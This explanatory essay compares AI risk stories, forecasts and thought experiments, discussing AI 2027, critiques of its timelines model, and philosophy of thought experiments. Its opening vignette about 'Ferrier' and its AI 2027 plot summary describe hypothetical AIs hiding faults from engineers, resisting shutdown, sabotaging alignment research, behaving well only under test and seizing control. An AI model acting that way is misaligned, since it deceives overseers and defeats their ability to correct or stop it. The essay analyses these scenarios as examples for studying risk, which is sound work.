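# AI risk stories as forecasts and as thought experiments

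## What AI risk stories are and how they differ from forecasts and thought experiments

An AI risk story is a narrative that traces specific steps from the present, or from some assumed state of artificial intelligence, to a harmful outcome. Some are a page long, while others cover several years month by month. AI safety researchers, forecasters, bloggers and fiction writers have all written them, but they disagree about the stories' purpose. LessWrong, a web forum where many of the stories appeared, describes them as narratives of potential catastrophes that people often use to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". That description doesn't settle what a reader should believe after reading one.

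A made-up miniature shows the difficulty. As a story it might go like this:

> In March a company puts an AI system called Ferrier in charge of its research. Ferrier chooses the experiments, runs them and files a report every Friday. In May it detects that training has left it with a fault. It favours whatever experiments get it more computers, useful or not. If the engineers knew, they would retrain it and it would get fewer computers, so Ferrier never mentions the fault in its reports. Results are good, and the engineers stop reading the logs. In September Ferrier trains its successor, which has the same fault and runs partly on machines that the company does not administer. In October the director orders a shutdown, but the system keeps running.

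This is also a scenario, which is a description of one possible course of events, with or without a claim about how likely it is. An AI risk story is a scenario that ends badly. The tale of Ferrier doesn't commit its author to a probability, so the author wouldn't be proved wrong if no such thing had happened by 2030.

Turned into a forecasting question, the same material looks like this:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an AI company or a government agency publish a report that an AI system directing the company's research hid a fault from staff, and that they then failed for at least 24 hours to shut the system down?

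A forecaster answers with a number, say 20%. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, in a form that someone can later check, ideally with a probability. Ferrier and the unread logs have gone, and with them any explanation of how a competent company ends up in this position. In exchange the question covers every route to the same event, including routes that the story's author never thought of. (It misses some too. A company that lost control and kept quiet about it would count as a "no".)

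The thought experiment is the shortest of all:

> Suppose an AI that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Would the company's tests reveal it?

The tests would not distinguish this system from a harmless one, because they record only behaviour under test, and by assumption that behaviour is good. A thought experiment is an imagined case that people use to test a claim by working out what would follow. This one refutes the claim that an AI which passes the company's tests is safe to use, and it needs no date or probability to do so. It does not show that such an AI will ever exist. It also assumes that the system never misbehaves during a test. If the system mistook one test in fifty for ordinary use and misbehaved, a company that ran 200 independent tests would catch it about 98% of the time.

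Ferrier is a misaligned AI, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, defined an aligned AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. His definition implies a narrower sense of misalignment, since an AI that tries to help but makes mistakes would still count as aligned.

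Ferrier also does AI research, which produces a new Ferrier. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes a related term, recursive self-improvement, as AI systems designing, training and deploying more capable successors. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations then take about 23 months, instead of the sixty they would take without the speed-up. Real research may not accelerate so regularly, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. But part of the mechanism is no longer hypothetical. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities,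 that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

### The kinds of story, and why people asked for them

LessWrong's index of the genre, *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, includes several kinds. Short sketches give few or no dates and follow one way things could go wrong; Christiano and the researcher Andrew Critch both wrote influential ones. Long dated scenarios, such as *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), describe events in chronological order and may take half an hour or more to read. Fiction adds characters and a plot, as in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, and some of it is interactive, such as *LifeKeeper Diaries* (2024).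 A branching scenario splits at a decision. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues carried one history into 2027 and then gave it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They wrote the race ending first and added the other because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

People inside the field were the first to ask for such stories. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario from August 2021, quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, asking somebody to write down what the world would be like, including world GDP, in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not write even one consistent trajectory himself, except for a ridiculously fast one. Kokotajlo complained that serious conversation about the future stayed highly abstract, and that most story writers start from an ending and arrange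 events to reach it. So he wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued year by year. He thought Christiano's sketches came close to what was needed, but they had no dates or durations and hardly any numbers.

Two months earlier, in the announcement *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo had proposed that people write future histories together and then attack the implausible parts of one another's drafts. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" AI Impacts made this a continuing collection, the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). It wanted to check that abstract views about AI, from reassuring ones to ones that end in extinction, each have at least one plausible concrete version. Authors were to revise their stories until complaints about realism subsided. That procedure should weed out stories with plot holes, but it does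 much less to separate probable stories from merely coherent ones. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection.

The AI 2027 team later judged that the public wanted stories too. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote much of the scenario's prose, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that heads of AI companies were promising artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can do with their mind) within a few years. People, he said, looked at chatbots that could run a web search and asked how these would turn into AGI. He wanted a story to supply the "transitional fossils" between the two. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

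In the online question-and-answer session *AMA* (April 2021), someone asked Christiano why so few people had written AI risk stories. He was not sure, but he offered several guesses. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it is useful and write vaguer accounts instead, which may describe reality better but with less detail. It was also unclear what anyone would do with a story. Most researchers had a specific plan for how their work would help, whereas a story was more of a public good, somewhat useful to many people but a priority for few. Writing one is slow and hard, and it can be embarrassing. Any detailed story that an author can finish in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background, and the author can expect others to hold the mistake against the whole view. Finally, many of the people most drawn to futurism expected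 AI to take off so fast that there was little story to tell.

This surprised the questioner, who had assumed that researchers choose their projects with a particular catastrophe in mind. Christiano replied that most researchers do have expectations about specific questions, such as how explicitly future systems will represent their preferences. A story combines many such guesses, and at least one is likely to be wrong even when each is sensible.

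### How probable is a story?

By the conjunction rule, a story can never be more probable than any one of its steps. The probability of the whole story is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who gives each such step an 80% chance should give the whole story only about 11%.

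This is less damaging than it looks, because a story's conclusion seldom depends on every step. A step is essential if the conclusion would not follow without it. The hidden fault is essential, but Ferrier's Friday reports and the month of September are not. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 35%, but if four are enough for the conclusion, the chance of those four is 66%. One step can also make another more likely. Engineers who have stopped reading the logs will very probably miss a faulty successor as well, so the chance of that step given the earlier one may be close to 100%.

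The company could also lose control in other ways. For example, engineers might read every log but fail to understand what they read. The probability of the outcome is the total over every route that leads to it. If a story has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the probability of its outcome is therefore at least one in a thousand and could be much higher.

Readers can also confuse the modal year of an event with its median year. The modal year is the most likely year for the event, and the median year is the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. Say a forecaster gives some milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the median year is 2030, because the first four figures add up to 50%. The forecaster also thinks it 82% likely that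 the milestone won't arrive in 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because delays can last for decades but the technology can't arrive earlier than today.

AI 2027 is the standard example. A note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the scenario kept its date when Kokotajlo's median moved later because 2027 was still his modal prediction and changing the scenario would have been annoying. He suggested that readers treat it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Several newspapers, including the Guardian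 and the Independent, later compared the old mode with a different statistic, a figure that the group's new model produced from median settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 by January 2026. It has changed again since then, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

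An author who always writes down the likeliest next step can also end up with a story in which events happen too fast. Suppose a story has ten steps, each of which independently has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking six. One month is the likelier duration for every step, so the story finishes in ten months. But the chance that all ten steps go that quickly is only 0.6%, and the median total is thirty months.

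We can judge a forecaster's skill only over many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance do happen. In *AI #194* (2026), an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz applies this to people who now warn about 2027. Even for well-calibrated forecasters, half of events arrive later than their median estimate, so if 2027 passes quietly, these people should lose some credibility, but not much. He compares them to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. Had Clinton won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

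A forecaster can be well calibrated just by quoting the historical average for every question. The Brier score also rewards forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all of a forecaster's questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 20% forecast on the Ferrier question scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the answer turns out to be no, and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it turns out to be yes. If the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.16. A forecast of 0% would raise it to 0.20, and a forecast of 50% would raise it to 0.25, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. The story of Ferrier can't be scored this way because it doesn't state a probability.

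An AI risk story can be meant to show that something can happen, that it probably will, or what to do if it does. Christiano once explained why hardly anyone wrote concrete stories, but Patel, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says that Christiano now "articulates a concrete scenario" in which AI becomes powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. In the lectures in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build as fast as they can. He added that any such figure is a subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases behind it. Readers could learn from his scenario how a takeover might work even if they doubt that estimate, and those who accept it might use the scenario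 mainly to find where defences are missing. Kokotajlo and colleagues give predictive accuracy as the goal of AI 2027, whereas corporate planners have long written scenarios that they do not expect to come true.

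## The view that a detailed scenario is a forecast

AI 2027 reads like a story but is meant to be judged as a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, explained the difference to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, and that it is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He had noticed the contrast years earlier at a workshop on stories about AI. Some participants, including him, wrote timelines of dated events, while others described something like a day in a character's life in 2035 with her AI husband.

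Trying to be accurate isn't enough to make a scenario accurate, but Kokotajlo argues that writing out a whole path helps because it teaches the writer something. Someone who writes period by period has to decide what companies, governments and the public do between the arrival of powerful AI and catastrophe, which an abstract argument can skip. For *What 2026 looks like*, he had to work out what chatbots would say when users asked them about their feelings, and how companies would then train them to reply. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI in which one company pulled ahead, he realised that rivals a few months behind would suddenly have a motive to call for regulation.

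His favourite example came from a role-playing game the team ran while writing AI 2027. Someone suggested that very capable AIs could design a lie detector that works on humans. Two governments could then question each other's leaders daily about treaty violations, which allowed them to make treaties that neither would otherwise have trusted. The president in the game also used the device to test officials for loyalty. Many were disloyal, and the crisis ended in a coup and a countercoup.

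None of this is evidence that anyone will build such a device. The game produced a question worth studying, and would have done so even if every player had thought the plot absurd. Scenarios are therefore worth writing for their benefit to the writer, though that benefit is only a weak reason to believe them.

Kokotajlo also argues that written forecasts make people accountable, because readers can check a dated prediction years later. He thinks dozens of people could have matched the accuracy of his 2021 scenario, but they were busy with their jobs at AI companies and research groups. In his view, if more people wrote scenarios, experts' knowledge would spread faster, and people who only think they understand the field would leave a record of their mistakes. He told Sun that "it's going to be a mess in 2027," when he expects his team to have got some things right and critics to concentrate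 on the rest.

Kokotajlo admits that the chance of this exact scenario happening is extremely small. Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft, told AXRP that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as when AI overtakes humans, whether it is misaligned and how far governments get involved. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. In the story, J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, but Kokotajlo isn't confident that Vance will even run. A fair grader would therefore care a lot about the speed of AI progress and hardly at all about Vance. But both appear in the same matter-of-fact prose, so readers have to guess which events the team considered likely. The numerical forecasts in a panel beside the text are easier to grade.

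### The plot, and how the team wrote it

The story opens in mid-2025 with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in the lead. By early 2026 its AIs make software progress 1.5 times as fast as humans would alone, and by early 2027 they can do nearly all of its coding. China steals the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and is soon only months behind. In an intelligence explosion lasting about a year, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Its AI at that stage, Agent-4, is misaligned, and staff notice signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. An employee quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself, humans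 hand the AIs more and more decisions, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs, unaware that both are misaligned, and in 2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer way of building AI. The American AI turns out to be aligned but China's does not, the two countries make a similar deal, and humanity survives.

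Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw that draft away and started again. Lifland's first draft dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication, and the draft that became AI 2027 dates from that December. When they got to 2027 and events turned strange, they ran several tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and took ideas from them. They considered using the events of one game as the plot but decided against it. About 25 exercises informed the scenario.

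More than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work, commented on drafts, most of them in one large round at the end of December 2024. The team asked think-tank researchers and congressional staff what they expected to happen in politics, and nobody really knew. In one early draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. The governor vetoed the bill, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it engaging. Kokotajlo estimates the total effort at five people working full-time for more than half a year.

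Working forwards makes it harder for an author to choose an ending and bend events towards it, which was Kokotajlo's complaint about other people's stories. The team tried to write a hopeful ending in which the world gains years to solve alignment instead of two or three months, but according to Lifland they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic. He considers that failure informative. It shows what the team finds plausible, though writers with different views of China might have managed it. Lifland accepts that the published slowdown ending needs humanity to be luckier than it should expect to be. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents only its author's views, describes that ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

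Alongside the story the team published five research supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credits them with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. That suggests that the research came first and the story illustrated it. The history that Lifland gave AXRP is messier:

- Romeo Dean, who also wrote the security supplement, did much of the compute forecast early, and the team carried its numbers straight into the story.
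- The AI goals supplement began as a list of hypotheses that the authors made because they didn't know what Agent-4 would want. They put the likeliest one into the plot.
- The takeoff forecast, which covers the time from automated coding to superintelligence, came later. It affected how far apart the story places its milestones.
- The timelines forecast also came late and mostly explained reasoning that the authors had already done. Moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so they made few changes.

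For the takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long the company's staff would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. In Lifland's example, three years of human work at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year. The speed-ups came from rough calculations and surveys. The estimates for unaided human work were rougher, and Lifland thinks the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know even how to ask people for them.

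The timelines model was built after the date was chosen, so a fault in it doesn't show that the choice of 2027 was groundless, but the model also isn't an independent calculation that arrived at 2027. Kokotajlo's original grounds were more intuitive. In 2024 AI already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, developers had barely begun to train for those, and he knew of no benchmark whose trend would reach the top score later than 2027.

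### The likeliest path is not a typical one

An author who always writes down the most likely next step will leave out surprises, as well as making events happen too fast. Suppose, as Lifland did on AXRP, that something really surprising has a 3% chance of happening each month. "Nothing surprising" is then the best guess for every month. But if the months are independent, the chance of going 36 months without a surprise is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A three-year story made entirely of best guesses would therefore include no surprises, even though the chance of at least one is about 67%.

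The quiet history, with no surprises, is still the most likely single history. A history with a surprise only in month fourteen has a chance of about 1%, but there are 36 such histories, one for each month, and together they add up to 37%. An author who wants the most probable path should therefore include no surprises, while one who wants a path that resembles real life should include one, even though both the kind of surprise and its timing will almost certainly be wrong.

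The AI 2027 team never worked out exactly which of these they wanted. Lifland says the aim was roughly to include as much detail as possible while staying plausible, without making the world too normal. In retrospect, he thinks they should probably have included more crazy events, though he understands why they didn't, since each one gives critics something improbable to point at.

The essay for MIRI calls the resulting path "unrealistically smooth" and lists what might disturb it: tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war, a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. It adds that surprises could slow things down more than they could speed them up, because a hardware breakthrough would have a smaller effect than firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation. If that is right, a story without surprises will usually have dates that are too early.

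The AIs' goals raise a similar problem. In the story, they come to value for their own sake the things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources. Lifland recalled that the authors gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They chose it because nothing else on their list was clearly more likely and they had to give the AIs some goal. Even at the higher figure, they thought their account of Agent-4's goals was 80% likely to be wrong. The MIRI essay predicts a messier collection of desires left over from training.

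The exact goal need not matter if most of the other candidates would also lead to a takeover. But some of the candidates were ways for things to go well. Kokotajlo thought that an aligned AI would follow its developers' written specification, while Lifland thought that it would have the goals they intended. The plot depends on the broader assumption that the AIs are misaligned, and the method did little to help the team decide whether they would be. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how the team had decided this, Lifland said that it was probably just their median view going in. No supplement forecasts the difficulty of alignment as the takeoff supplement forecasts speed, and Lifland described himself as generally confused about the odds.

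The deaths at the end of AI 2027, its most famous event, are even less certain. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AIs in control of the world would kill all humans at under 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of their resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines supplement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, reported that everyone agreed it was of high quality. The supplement forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Titotal mainly criticized the simpler of the supplement's two models, which extrapolates METR's measurements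 of AI "time horizons". An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes 80% of the time.

The model gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, and 10% to something slower. The other 45% went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months. With the model's median of 4.5 months for T, and 0.9 for d, ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take 40. No number of doublings, however large, takes more than 45 months, so at that point the horizon becomes infinite. On the exponential curve the same 45 months is enough for exactly ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time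 work. (Both figures ignore the extra speed that the model adds as AI starts to help with research.)

titotal thought the reasons for the choice of curve were far too weak, given how much depends on it. The value of d had little justification, and the original model treated it as if it were known exactly. Lifland doesn't dispute this. He told AXRP that the team more or less decided that 0.9 seemed reasonable and put no uncertainty on it. Yet lowering d from 0.95 to 0.85 cuts the time the horizon takes to become infinite from 90 months to 30.

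As titotal also pointed out, the present time horizon doesn't appear in the formula. If today's AIs could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the model would still give them an infinite horizon in 45 months. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AIs already are. If we work backwards from 15 minutes at the same 10% per doubling, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach infinity. This deals with the absurd case, but it also means that the formula works only if the present doubling time is right, and the AI 2027 team was unsure of that. By December 2025 the team's median for it had moved from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

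They stand by the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is about definitions. An AI that is better than humans at coding tasks of every length would succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend must at some point outrun an exponential. METR's own researchers have argued the same. Their second argument is that moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with all kinds of tasks, whereas moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many unrelated pieces of knowledge.

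This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but a much weaker one that it bends before 2028. The authors allow that growth could stay nearly exponential until close to the end, though they don't expect that. Lifland tested his intuitions by comparing the difficulty of various jumps without looking at what the comparisons implied for d. Comparing hours with weeks gave 0.93 and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7, so no single value of d fits his beliefs.

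The authors conceded some points to titotal. Running the model backwards gave a superexponential curve that fitted past measurements badly, and they traced this to a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research. They also accepted criticism of how they had assembled their second, more complex model. They liked the section in which titotal drew several curves through the same data and got very different futures, and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

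The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the bug alone moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. With Lifland's parameters, all the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously, but a model whose median moves by 27 months when two outsiders check it is poor evidence for any particular year.

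Lifland told AXRP about another mistake in the original model. The model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research at a given moment, software progress runs twice as fast from then on. It did not account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the later model, a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10ᴹ, and the next tenfold gain requires the total stock of research to grow by a factor of 10ᵝ. Progress from software alone is faster than exponential if M is greater than β. The team estimates M partly by asking people at AI companies how much better their best researchers are than their typical ones, and estimates β from the history of the field. Nobody can measure M well yet, but the later model makes clear what people are disagreeing about.

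Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data, get an infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027, and be just as justified. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until people find a trend whose extrapolation they can agree on. He thought METR's trend was the best so far, but by the time of the interview METR's tasks had become nearly too easy to measure AI progress.

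The remaining disagreement is about whether a weak model is worth having. According to titotal, people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual reasons or empirical validation, and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Someone who ignores AI when making that choice has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong reply by someone who works on AI governance, expresses doubt that plans robust to extreme uncertainty exist in that field. These are fair points about why people need estimates, but they don't make the AI 2027 estimate any better. A student who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving during law school might enrol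 anyway, and would have no use for a month-by-month story about 2027.

### Who the story leaves out

A scenario that follows a single path has to specify which actors matter. AI 2027 has one leading American company, with its rivals three to nine months behind. The MIRI essay argues that this is very wrong, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and differed in important ways, and because researchers carry ideas between them when they change jobs or talk at parties.

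Lifland largely agrees. He told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, so the team assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked tighter by the time they were close to publishing, but they kept the assumption because changing it would have affected every later chapter. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that this matters for more than the scenario's realism. Competing companies would release their best systems sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do. They might also cut more corners on safety. Power would be less concentrated, and some companies' AIs might be aligned while others' were not. Steven Veld, a scholar the team mentored, later wrote a scenario with several competing AIs.

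Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, have hardly any role in the story either. Alexander's explanation in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* is that the best open models in the scenario are a year or two behind the leading companies, and the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. When the leaders pass human level, open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025, and too weak to check superintelligence. Governments may also press developers to stop releasing models that criminals could use for hacking.

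The omission follows from the assumed speed, and the authors are much less sure of that speed than the story suggests. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. If it took ten years, a developer two years behind would reach any level short of superintelligence long before the leader had finished, and would belong near the centre of the story. More branches could show this, and Kokotajlo hoped other people would write them. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but he told Sun that only about fifteen arrived and most were poor. One entrant, titotal, submitted a scenario called "Slopworld" and said explicitly that it wasn't a forecast.

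### The dispute over the title

When the project started, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication his median had moved later, and 2027 was only at or near the team's modal year. They kept the date, which was also in the title.

Critics objected that the title "AI 2027" implied a forecast that none of the authors believed. Anyone who sees a year in a forecast's title will assume that the forecasters expect the event in that year, but Lifland, whose median was 2031, thought it clearly more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. In the authors' defence, they disclosed the difference in the first footnote, and a story has to be set in some year. They added a longer note to the front page only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

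Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" helped focus more attention on dates than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median forecast. He isn't sure the name was a bad choice, because many people came away believing that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the team's intended message. When the team later published results from a new model, journalists attributed Lifland's figures to the better-known Kokotajlo, even though the page gave Lifland's name right beside the graphs.

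The MIRI essay's author expected humans to lose control in about 2028. He predicted early on that people would later think the scenario had been too fast, because some unlikely event that the story left out would cause a delay. He also predicted that few readers would remember that the scenario's authors had expected a delay, and he wished they had said so more visibly.

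## What philosophers say a thought experiment can establish

A thought experiment doesn't predict anything, so nobody can refute it by waiting to see what happens. Philosophers have asked instead how anyone can learn about the world from an imagined case. A favourite example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, from a dialogue in his *Two New Sciences*. Michael Fowler reprints the passage in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*.

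Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, holds that bodies falling through the same medium move at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, gets him to agree to two more things. Every falling body has a natural speed, which only a push or some resistance can change. And if we join a fast body to a slow one, the slow one holds the fast one back while the fast one hurries the slow one along. Salviati then takes a large stone that falls at speed eight and a small one that falls at speed four, and ties them together:

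1. The small stone holds back the large one, so the pair falls at less than eight.
2. The pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it falls at more than eight. (If speed is strictly proportional to weight, it falls at twelve.)
3. It can't do both.

Simplicio is baffled because he still thinks extra weight should add speed. Salviati replies that a handful of hemp makes a stone heavier on a balance but doesn't press down on the stone when both are falling. A man feels a load on his shoulders only while he is holding it up. If he fell as fast as the load would, it couldn't press on him, just as a lance couldn't strike someone running away as fast as the attacker.

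The contradiction shows that at least one of Simplicio's assumptions is false, but not which. He could keep Aristotle's rule by denying that the small stone holds the large one back, because the tied stones form a single stone with a speed of twelve. Or he could say that the tied stones are still two bodies and the rule applies only to single bodies. Both replies look strained, but logic alone doesn't rule them out.

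The contradiction also does not prove that everything falls equally fast. Suppose that speed depended on density instead of weight. Two lead balls tied together are as dense as one, so they would fall as fast as one. Lead tied to cork has an average density between those of lead and cork, so it would fall at an intermediate speed. This rule is consistent but false, because lead and cork fall together in a vacuum. Galileo's Salviati concludes only that large and small bodies of the same specific gravity (in effect, the same density) fall at the same speed.

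In air, heavier balls do fall slightly faster. Aristotle, according to Salviati, claimed that a hundred-pound ball would fall a hundred cubits before a one-pound ball had fallen one. Salviati admits that the larger ball wins by two finger-breadths, but complains about critics who would use that small gap to distract from Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits. Still, the gap means that an argument that heavier balls can't fall faster must be wrong somewhere. The effect of air resistance depends on size and shape as well as weight, so two balls tied loosely side by side should land slightly after the large one alone, although together they are heavier. The argument therefore refutes the claim that greater weight always means greater speed, but a heavier ball may still often fall faster for some other reason.

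### Where the knowledge comes from

Galileo's dialogue can convince readers without their having to drop any stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) identifies the central puzzle of the subject as how we can learn about nature by thinking, without new observations.

John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. He claims that we can rewrite any thought experiment as an argument, and that we should believe its result only as far as that argument supports it. He also thinks that performing a thought experiment is simply working through an argument, often with some premises unstated. Facts about the world come in through the premises. For example, Salviati's load on the shoulders relies on readers having carried something heavy.

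Norton tests his account on thought experiments that contradict each other. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, producing a lift of *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius quadruples the area it sweeps, so at the same rate of turning it moves 4*m* of air a second and produces four times the lift. (Norton assumes blades shaped so that the air's speed depends only on the rate of turning.) If we then halve the rate of turning, the air moves half as fast and half as much of it passes each second, so the lift returns to 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. Repeating these two changes for ever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds up the helicopter. The opposing thought experiment starts with a rotor that isn't turning. It produces no lift, and doubling its size any number of times doesn't change that.

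At least one of the two must be wrong, and Norton thinks any account of thought experiments should help us find the mistake. On his account, we look for a false premise or a bad inference. Here the false premise is that endless doubling ends in something physically possible. Lift requires moving air, and at the limit no air moves. Every finite step is correct, so a reader who checked only those steps would miss the mistake.

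James Robert Brown takes nearly the opposite position in *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?*, where he argues that at least some thought experiments don't rely on knowledge gained through observation. He believes that Galileo exposed a contradiction in Aristotle's view and also saw that all bodies fall at the same speed, which was neither a truth of logic nor something he had derived from old data. According to Brown, laws of nature are relations between abstract entities that exist independently of us, and the right thought experiment lets us grasp these laws directly, though he allows that we can be mistaken when we do.

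Norton objects that we know when to distrust our eyes, such as in weak light, at a distance, or when judging depth with one eye covered, but we have no comparable warning when we misperceive a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who are drunk or distracted presumably intuit badly too. That is true but doesn't help much, because a sober person can find both rotor arguments convincing. Galileo's case also supports Brown less than it seems to. The move from the contradiction to equal speeds feels like an insight, but the false rule about density would have avoided the contradiction just as well.

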